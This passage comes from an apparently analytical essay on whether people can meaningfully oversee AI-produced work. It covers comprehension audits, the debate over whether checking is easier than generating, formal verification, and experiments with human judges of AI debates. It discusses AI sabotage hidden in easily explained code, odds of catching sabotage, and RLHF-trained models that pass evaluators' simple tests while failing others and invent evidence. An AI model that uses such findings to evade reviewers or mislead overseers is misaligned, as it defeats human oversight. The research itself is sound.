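Comments per line may have fallen for other reasons: better code needs fewer comments, AI reviewers may raise the obvious points first, and long automatically generated files add to the line count. Comments fell nearly as much where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI as where they did, though their methods miss much AI use. The difference in review rates between pull requests with and without AI disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. The very active accounts number only 42, and nobody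 checked whether they used AI. The study has no data on how many harmful or faulty changes got through. It provides fairly good evidence that scrutiny per line has fallen in open projects, but only indirect evidence about what happens inside AI companies.

### Making understanding a condition of approval

If people approve work they haven't understood, one remedy is to require understanding before approval counts. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes some way towards this. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stay alert to their own tendency to trust automation. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how much overseers have to understand.

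Article 14 doesn't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include those for law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so the engineer's may be one of them. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to set out how companies can comply. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include an AI company's use of AI to write its own code.

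Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to define how much understanding is enough. Their "cognitive integrity threshold" is the least a person must understand, in a given job, for her oversight to be real. She needs three abilities:

- to test an output instead of judging whether it sounds plausible,
- to reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure,
- to recognise when a task has gone beyond safe limits and someone should stop it.

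Strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. An engineer who can explain every relay but doesn't recognise an unsafe situation is below the threshold. She doesn't need to be able to do all the work by hand, and a programmer doesn't need to remember a language's exact syntax. But Lin and colleagues want people to show these abilities without AI help, to test whether they could still reason if the AI were wrong or unavailable.

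Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly at the threshold rather than gradually. They argue that AI makes up for missing understanding while the work is routine, so nobody notices the decline until something unusual happens. That explains why an organisation might discover the loss suddenly, but the loss itself could still have been gradual. They do not measure where the threshold lies in any job.

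### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for AI companies, which they call a comprehension audit. It tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research or code understand it:

1. Independent experts spend months inside the company, with access to its code and plans. They pick a piece of work, either at random or because of a warning sign, such as a team that has tripled its output while its reviewers comment less.
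2. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.
3. They question the team for up to about ninety minutes. The team may use software to find and display its work but not to analyse it or to answer. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain it, and that understanding should date from when the team approved the work.
4. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team must know the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons for its decisions thoroughly, and must be familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field understands this poorly.
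5. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team can show that it understands. Repeated failures cost the team's unit its right to release anything, and the company has to withdraw what it has already released.

A team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. Individuals face no punishment, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know. The ban on AI help needs enforcing in person, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did.

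In one of the paper's invented examples, a program runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best result to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks about experiments that stop early, he says that the program leaves them out. A colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in their missing scores with the median from completed experiments, so an unfinished experiment could rank first. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although a reviewer had approved every change and the code had passed its automatic tests.

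### What a sample of audits can detect

Auditors can examine only a small part of a company's work, so they rely on sampling. If a share p of all contributions would fail an audit, and auditors pick n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75^17) of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If 25% of the work would fail but auditors miss half of the failures, they need 35 audits instead of 17 to reach 99%.

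Seventeen passes in a row would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the failure rate could still be as high as about 16% (at 95% confidence). A sample is also evidence about a company's general habits, not about any particular change. If the company made 2,000 contributions in three months and nobody understood 500 of them, 17 audits would find about four. The other 496 would remain in use unless the company then looked for them. Such audits can show that a veto has become empty, but they don't restore the review that each proposal should have had.

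Even a team that passes the audit may have approved something harmful. In another invented example, an engineer passes because he understands what he did and can discuss it, even though his reasoning about a strange test result is wrong. A misaligned AI could also write code whose design is easy to explain but which is harmful in a detail that no auditor asks about.

### Whether companies could afford to pass

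The audits would take little time by the standards of an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the time needed to give the auditors access and teach them how the company works. Requiring teams to understand their work would be the larger burden. A team that can properly follow only a quarter of what it produces would have to cut its output by three quarters, unless it made the work easier to follow, for example with simpler designs and better documentation.

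Nobody knows how much current work would fail, because no company has tried the procedure. Bodkin and colleagues think serious failures could be too rare for a trial to count, whereas the remarks from Anthropic and OpenAI staff suggest they might be common. If most work failed, an honest audit would stop most releases. The company could then slow to the pace at which its staff can understand the work, or ask for an easier audit. Lin and colleagues warn that when an organisation rewards speed, its staff learn to satisfy checks with as little thought as possible, which would leave its managers with only formal authority.

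Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge the competitive pressure and propose to counter it with auditors the company doesn't choose. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though neither promise covers tests of what staff understand. Any company could limit its output to what its people can read, but it couldn't make them understand a proposal beyond human ability. If only one company limited its output, however, it would fall behind its rivals, so Bodkin and colleagues want governments eventually to require the same audits of all of them.

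## Which kinds of proposal are easier to check than to make

How much a company would have to slow down for its staff to follow their own work depends on how much easier it is to check work than to produce it. Christiano thinks checking is usually much easier. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this belief, and puts the chance that Christiano is basically right about it at approximately zero.

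### Flaws that buyers don't know to look for

Wentworth draws his evidence from objects in his own house. If he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he thinks he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He bought the object anyway because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix the flaw. For example, he has often sat at desks where the screen's position bent his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusted without noticing, and when his neck hurt later, he had to investigate to find out why.

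He expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI: the work will pass their checks but fail in some important way they didn't think to check. He gives such delegation some chance of succeeding but doesn't expect it to usually work.

Rohin Shah, who took Christiano's side in the discussion, replied that the claim is that checking is easier than making, even if checking is still hard. He argued that a hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against this claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw.

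Shah's reply defends Christiano's claim, but how well a veto protects the public depends on how often the reviewer catches harm, which doesn't follow from how hard the proposal was to make. If a set of relay settings takes ten years of work to produce and one year to check, checking is ten times easier, but an engineer who has until the evening still can't do it.

Mark Xu, also on Christiano's side, objected that even if some properties are hard to check, the important ones may not all be. Wentworth answered that a single hard-to-check property is a serious enough problem if people's survival depends on it. His examples include whether an AI system is strategically deceiving people and whether it will build another AI. Xu replied that deception takes many forms and that people can detect some of them. Each detection is evidence about what a training method tends to produce, so developers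 can change the method or stop using it. This would help most if crude deception usually appeared before the subtle kind. But Xu also thought that current understanding was too poor to give developers much chance of finding every fatal flaw in a powerful system.

### A program that halts

Wentworth's earlier post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* takes its main example from computer science. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running for ever. Anyone can write a program that halts, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

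Checking a solution seems to be easier than finding one for problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Wentworth criticizes the intuition that people take from this, pointing out that the claim is much less impressive than it sounds because it covers only problems already selected for being easy to check.

The usual reply is that a reviewer only has to judge the one program in front of her, so she doesn't need a method that works for every possible program. If it is a single line that prints "hello", she can see that it halts. If she can't tell, Christiano says, she can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone brings a pile of 6.000001 inches, she can ask for a taller one instead of getting better measuring instruments.

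The reviewer can also ask for evidence. One reader noted that it is easy to multiply two large primes and very hard for anyone else to recognise the result as a product of two primes. But whoever made the number can supply the primes. The reviewer can then check them with one multiplication and two quick primality tests, and can refuse any number that comes without its factors.

Wentworth thinks that having a reviewer send back proposals she is unsure about works poorly against an adversary, because the dangerous proposals are the ones she is wrongly sure about. He also says people seem competent to review scientific papers only because they don't have to catch every error. If missing one meant a death sentence, he expects almost nobody would feel able to review papers. Christiano replied that nobody would feel able to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation requires only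 a meaningful probability of catching fraud.

Whether a meaningful chance of catching sabotage is enough depends on the stakes of each proposal. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of sabotage. If an AI system sabotages ten separate jobs, they have about a 97% chance of catching it at least once, and they can then stop using it. But if a single sabotaged proposal is enough to black out a region, the system has a 70% chance of causing the blackout.

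Christiano conceded that checking whether arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can put all his effort into one hiding place while the reviewer has to search everywhere. He proposed having other AI systems look for the flaw, as in debate, and asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise after someone points them out. He had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He added that juries often reach unreliable verdicts even though each side's lawyer can point out the flaws in the other's case.

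If someone claims that a program has a security flaw but nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove the flaw exists by breaking into the system. Christiano also pointed out that software has this advantage over a jury trial.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its quality. Work in what he calls "number go up" domains has a score, such as how accurately a language model predicts internet text. In normal science, his term for a category that includes most of physics and biology, people also have to judge how well an experiment was designed and what its results mean, but further experiments and mathematics help to settle disagreements. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debate, people can only think about the work and argue, and they aren't shown the right answer afterwards.

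He is most optimistic about automating work with a score and least optimistic about conceptual work. An AI system can still cheat on a score, since one trained to pass a set of tests may learn to bypass them. But the division gives a rough order of difficulty for other proposals too. A formal mathematical proof has no score, but checking it gives a verdict that is at least as clear.

### Mathematics

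On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a post on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so two different starting points never lead to the same result.

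The counterexample takes three numbers x, y and z to these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can check where the three points go by substituting them into the formulas. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. The determinant takes longer by hand, but software can calculate it at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result in the proof checker Isabelle, in an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

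Finding the map was far harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calls the check "an extremely quick verification" of something that looks like a miracle. For a map of this kind, the determinant could contain up to 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. Each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so he thinks brute force would be very unlikely to find it. People knew the conjecture was false before they worked out a geometric explanation, and Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for one step.

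A counterexample is a single object that people can inspect, whereas the proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 concerns every possible algorithm, including those that nobody has invented. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two matrices, which are square tables of numbers, grows with their size. The schoolbook method has exponent 3, so doubling the number of rows and columns makes the work 8 times as large. With an exponent of 9/4, it becomes about 4.8 times as large. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4, and mathematicians soon re-proved the result in several ways. For example, Shpilka (2026) rewrote the argument for human readers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The 111-page paper of 24 November proves that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

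OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. A person or an AI system writes a Lean proof in steps so small that a compact program called the kernel can test each one against fixed rules of logic. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so people can accept a proof from a system they don't trust.

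People can also check a formal proof without reading it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the 257,771-line formal proof and ran it through two separate proof-checking kernels, both of which accepted it. Reading the proof at one minute a line would take a person about two working years.

### Why people still have to understand the statement

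The kernel checks that the proof establishes a certain statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. They can do so in this case, because the file that contains the statement is short and readable, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The file defines what qualifies as an algorithm, counts every addition, subtraction or multiplication as one unit, and contains the claim that the best achievable exponent is 9/4.

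The file doesn't allow division, although the paper's main theorem does. This makes little difference, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms can usually avoid division without changing the exponent. The Lean proof also doesn't cover the paper's minimum number of operations for every size of matrix, so anyone who needs that number has to rely on the ordinary written proof. OpenAI warns that results it hasn't formalised may contain errors, and in October it withdrew three such manuscripts after someone found a wrong sign.

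Mistakes in formal statements are common enough that a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) warned researchers not to claim they had solved an olympiad problem when they had really solved "a broken problem from a poorly maintained database". A statement can be true but useless. If the control-room system proved that the grid would survive every storm with winds both above 200 and below 100 kilometres an hour, the kernel would accept the proof, because no such storm exists. Another result from Go Check Yourself concerns the size of every circuit that can test whether the items in a list are all different. It would be trivially true in the same way if no circuit could do this, so the group also proved that suitable circuits exist.

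Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that OpenAI published the 9/4 paper without noticing that it also contained the first proof that circuits for this task must grow faster than the list itself. Two outsiders spotted the proof after publication. An overlooked consequence is a bonus in mathematics, but a reviewer could overlook a harmful consequence of a plan in the same way, even after a proof checker had confirmed everything she asked about.

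Wentworth imagines an extreme case in which an AI system gives him a formal proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him, judged by his own long-term values. He couldn't check the claim even with a perfect proof-checking kernel, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. As one reader replied, the obstacle is that nobody has managed to write the problem down, not a lack of computing power.

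### Software

Programmers mostly check software by running it on examples. If an honest mistake affects 1% of inputs, a thousand random tests will almost certainly find it. A deliberate trap can affect far fewer inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. If the program misbehaves on only one of those inputs, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it.

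Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification for every input. Turing's result and its extensions rule out a checker that works for all programs, but the newsletter Computer Things points out that checking can still be possible for particular kinds of program and input. Developers can also require whoever writes the program to supply the proof. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato conclude that discovering true claims about a program is harder than checking claims that someone else supplies. This supports Christiano, as long as the claims are the right ones.

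Writing the specification is the difficult part. Someone who wants a program to sort a list might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that runs an electricity grid might need thousands of such conditions. Wentworth imagines a contractor delivering a large piece of C code. He thinks that expressing what he wants in a formal language would take as much work as writing the code himself, and that he might not know what he wants well enough to express it. He also expects a security expert would distrust the assumptions built into the verification tool.

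Decades ago, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the related argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification would matter less for programs than proofs do for mathematics, partly because real programs have complex specifications and keep changing. AI has weakened one practical objection to verification, since a system that can write a quarter of a million lines of formal proof can presumably write proofs about programs and update them after every change, but people still have to say what the programs are for.

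A partial specification can be enough to decide whether to veto a proposal. The engineer could ask for a proof that operators can cut the power to the data centre under every pattern of demand. The proof would be about a mathematical model of the grid, so somebody would still have to check that the model matches the real equipment.

### Experimental science

Wentworth describes a biology paper that claims a protein called FoxO controls inflammation after a certain kind of skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of invented data or misused statistics. But Wentworth says the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the claim is basically correct, however well someone reads it.

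Other laboratories can repeat the experiment. If FoxO has no such effect, and they use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, at most about one repetition in twenty will seem to confirm the claim by chance, and two independent laboratories will both seem to confirm it at most about once in 400 times. This check works even if the author is a persuasive and dishonest AI system, provided it has no influence over the laboratories that repeat the work. The laboratories may still misinterpret the result, and a repetition with the same design will repeat any flaw in the design.

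Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating this sort of research. He sees slower progress where experiments are harder to do. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to living brains, and economists often have to rely on existing data. He puts much alignment research in the same category as biology and physics, because researchers can test its claims on AI models. Some of these tests could be very expensive. If the ordinary way of training models produced deceptive ones, researchers might have to train many large models from scratch to find a better way.

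The main drawback of checking by experiment is that it is slow. An AI system might write a hundred biology papers in a day, and each could take a laboratory months to test. Reviewers would have to rely on the system's track record or test only some of the papers, and a deceptive system might predict which ones.

### Plans that work through society

Suppose the control-room system proposed a new way of pricing electricity, meant to prevent shortages over the next fifteen years. The engineer's colleagues could check the arithmetic and the legal details. But the plan's success would depend on what companies built in response, how households changed their habits, and whether the next government kept the plan. If shortages came anyway, people would disagree about whether the plan had caused them, because nobody could rerun the same fifteen years without it.

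Parts of such a plan, such as a trial in one town, are normal science. Judging whether the whole plan is wise belongs to Carlsmith's conceptual category. He thinks it would be risky to rely on people's ability to evaluate such work, because disagreement in philosophy, ethics and politics is widespread and lasts a long time. He still thinks human judgement has some value there, and he believes these fields have made progress. Waiting for results doesn't help much when each one takes years and there are few of them.

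Christiano and Wentworth's own dispute, over whether questions usually have easily checked answers, is of this kind. Both have thought about it for years and neither has persuaded the other. One reader remarked on how many clever people disagree about it. Another described how checking gets harder as the questions at a software company get broader. He can approve a colleague's finished code much faster than he could write it. He may not know whether it was the right feature to build until it has been used for months, and to be confident about the company's direction, he would want to make the decision himself.

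Conceptual claims can become testable later. Carlsmith counts the original 2018 proposal for debate as conceptual research, because nobody could properly test it with the AI systems of the time. Researchers can now test it with real judges and AI debaters.

### What makes a proposal easy to check

Four properties account for most of the differences between these cases. The ratings below are rough, and individual proposals vary a great deal.

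| | Precise specification | Time until a mistake shows | Undoing a mistake | Checking parts separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Yes, if the statement is right | As soon as the checker runs | Easy | Every step |
| Software | For some properties | Seconds to years | Often possible | Often, but parts interact |
| Laboratory science | Partial | Weeks to years | Usually possible | Often |
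| Plans for society | Rare | Years to decades | Often impossible | Rarely |

With a precise specification, the reviewer knows what to test and can have software do some of the testing. Quick feedback also lets her find out when her judgement was wrong and improve it. But early results can mislead. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that looked like an extraordinarily good investment until it collapsed.

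If people can notice and undo the damage in time, even a 30% chance of catching sabotage may be enough.

When a proposal has separable parts, several people can share the checking and find where something went wrong. Wentworth gives an example where the fault is hard to find. A product works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly, and when it fails at launch, the worker who built one connector still can't tell whether he was to blame. But checking parts one by one misses harm that comes from their combination, so the engineer could find nothing wrong at any of the 340 substations and still approve a dangerous plan.

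People can often give a proposal more of these properties. The engineer could insist that the system change only ten substations a week and keep the old settings ready to restore. She would learn how the new settings behaved before most of the grid depended on them. But the full change would take 34 weeks. The winter storm might pass before it was finished, and the rare pattern of demand that makes the settings dangerous might not occur in that time.

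A formal proof doesn't become harder to check when a more capable AI system writes it, because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof. But a more capable system might well design a fifteen-year pricing scheme whose real purpose is harder to see, and the people judging that scheme would have no comparable mechanical check.

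## What experiments with human judges have found

The people judging a fifteen-year pricing scheme would have to rely on their own judgement, perhaps while watching two AI systems debate it. Researchers have tested how well people judge in such situations by using questions that the judges don't know enough to answer but the researchers do.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the newest tests, which collected 507 judgements from people recruited online. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and lab-grown models of embryos.

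One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. Participants first said whether they thought anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights or had paid for exploratory research and concluded that they weren't viable. After reading three rounds of debate, they chose again. One debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants were told not to look anything up, so those who had never heard of Concorde could only decide which debater was more believable.

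Before the debate, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) chose the correct statement, and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. Another 80 people questioned a single AI advocate that argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

If all 92 judges had tossed a coin after the debate, the chance of at least 53 being right would have been about 9%, so the final score alone is weak evidence that they did better than chance. The rise from 41.3% is statistically significant, but guessing would also, on average, raise a score that started below 50%.

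The judges who changed their minds provide better evidence. Debate mostly changed the minds of judges who were wrong at first. Of those 54, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right at first switched to the wrong one. The single advocate changed minds about equally often in both directions, with 16 of the 39 who were wrong switching to the right answer and 18 of the 41 who were right switching to the wrong one. The advocate also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they had become no more accurate.

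Debate only partly corrected judges' false starting beliefs. Among judges who began with the wrong general idea, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20% to 44.4%, still below chance.

Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different question on the same topic after the debate, to see whether what they had learned carried over. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the final figure wasn't significantly above 50%.

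### More judges, and AI judges

Combining several people's answers produced the best scores. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. But where most of a group had started with the false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% for the other groups. Adding reviewers who share a misconception may therefore help very little. Discussing the debate in a chat room didn't help either, as people were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

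Developers would like to use weaker AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. Voting among AI judges brought no significant gain. Many of these models had probably learned the answers in training, so a debate gave them less new information than it gave people.

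The experiment has several limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. The questions were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, and none required a long chain of reasoning. The debaters also had no special training in debate, so their performance may be a poor guide to how systems that have learned to win would perform.

### Judges with strong beliefs

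Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 because many people had firm opinions about it, whereas few did about exascale computing. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. One claim they judged was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The AI system, GPT-4o, had reference sources to cite, and judges could ask it questions.

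In 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 sessions with a single adviser, which defended the wrong answer about half the time, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream beliefs had final accuracy 15.2 points higher with debate than with the adviser. Among sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Each person judged several claims, so the 896 sessions are weaker evidence than judgements from 896 different people would be.

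The adviser often talked judges out of correct answers. In 76 sessions, a judge with mainstream beliefs began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it. In about 60% of those sessions, the judge ended up choosing the wrong answer.

The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues let us treat the judge as a reviewer who accepts or rejects what the adviser says. Before the adviser spoke, judges agreed with 62% of the true answers it was about to defend and 39% of the false ones. Afterwards, these figures rose to 84% and 63%. The adviser mainly made judges more willing to agree with it. Their ability to tell true answers from false ones, d′, rose only from about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 2.1 for the discerning reviewer in the earlier table.

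### An AI that is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a harsh test, since real AI systems are usually right about questions like these and their users know it. Recchia and colleagues studied the more realistic case in two experiments, telling participants that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, whose answers were right for three of the four. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the AI, which was significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answers.

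Each participant faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases the AI had changed its answer during the conversation, and others involved slips or luck. Only 40 people, about one in five of the participants, found the correct answer by catching the AI in a contradiction or by combining information from different replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably wouldn't work against a competent deceiver.

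Overall, participants ended up agreeing with about 82% of the AI's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, almost the same as in the COVID-19 study. If 5% of proposals were harmful, about 4% of those approved by a reviewer with these rates would still be harmful.

Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before they started. This made no overall difference, but they did better than the other half on the questions the AI had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs repeating. It fits the idea that reviewers most need to hear the case against a proposal when the proposal is bad.

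The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. They saw GPT-4's answer first, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The freelancers' accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them.

Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms several may conclude that the whole answer is right. A $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't remove the effect. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106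 other participants. Ten people are too few to conclude much from, but their results suggest that reviewers should form their own view before reading the AI's recommendation.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the AI for longer were less likely to be right. One explanation is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. This strategy works only as long as people know things the AI doesn't.

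### Evidence that neither side can fake

In an earlier experiment, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, had the full text and could show judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who was wrong half the time.

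Judges also made mistakes for different reasons in debates than with a single adviser. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which more skilful debaters should do less often. In 52% of the wrong judgements with a single adviser, the adviser had obscured the evidence, a problem that would be worse with more skilful advisers. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, however, debate had no advantage over a single adviser.

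In 2024, Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters and a text hidden from the judges. Carro and colleagues write that human judges benefited substantially and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. According to Recchia and colleagues, when judges had a single adviser instead, they agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

The last column below shows roughly what these scores would mean for a veto, if 5% of proposals are harmful and the reviewer is as likely to approve a harmful proposal as to veto a harmless one.

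| | Evidence in the debate | Right after debate | Right after a single adviser | Harmful share of what debate judges would approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% | 1.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 70.1% | 60.0% | 2.2% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debaters' claims only | 57.6% | 48.8% | 3.7% |

Accuracy was higher where judges had better evidence, though the studies also differed in their questions, judges and debaters. The hidden-text experiments were also a favourable case because the judges could have understood the story if they had been able to read it. Quotations from a file of relay settings might not help an engineer who already has the whole file and can't follow it.

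### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much harder an AI system's mistakes are to notice after training on human approval. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and did not instruct the models to mislead anyone.

Thirty-five evaluators judged answers to reading questions, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. They accepted 41% of wrong answers before the models were trained and 65% afterwards. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The training barely improved the models' accuracy on either task.

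On the programming task, evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others, and its code became harder to read. On the reading questions, the model learned to invent evidence or cite only the evidence that supported its answer.

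In earlier work, a tool that examines a model's internals was almost perfect at detecting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on these models, so planted deception may be easier to find than deception that arises by accident. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. With an hour, they might have caught far more of the errors.

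### Where checking breaks down

In a newer study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI agent to write short Python programs, and followed them through the whole process of checking the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's program contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch, and participants were told that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects.

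In one task, the program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error because the balance should then be zero, though rerunning the supplied example would not.

Laziness explains few of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 40 they examined something relevant to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they looked at the evidence but didn't see what it meant. When participants rated their confidence about a defect they had missed, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have revealed little.

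More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first programs had done. Practice with feedback may therefore help, at least for people who know that more defects are coming.

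Even a reviewer who notices a problem may not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in its AI system's ratings of teaching videos and showed the ratings to experts. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, a d′ of about 1. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

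### Teams of people and AI

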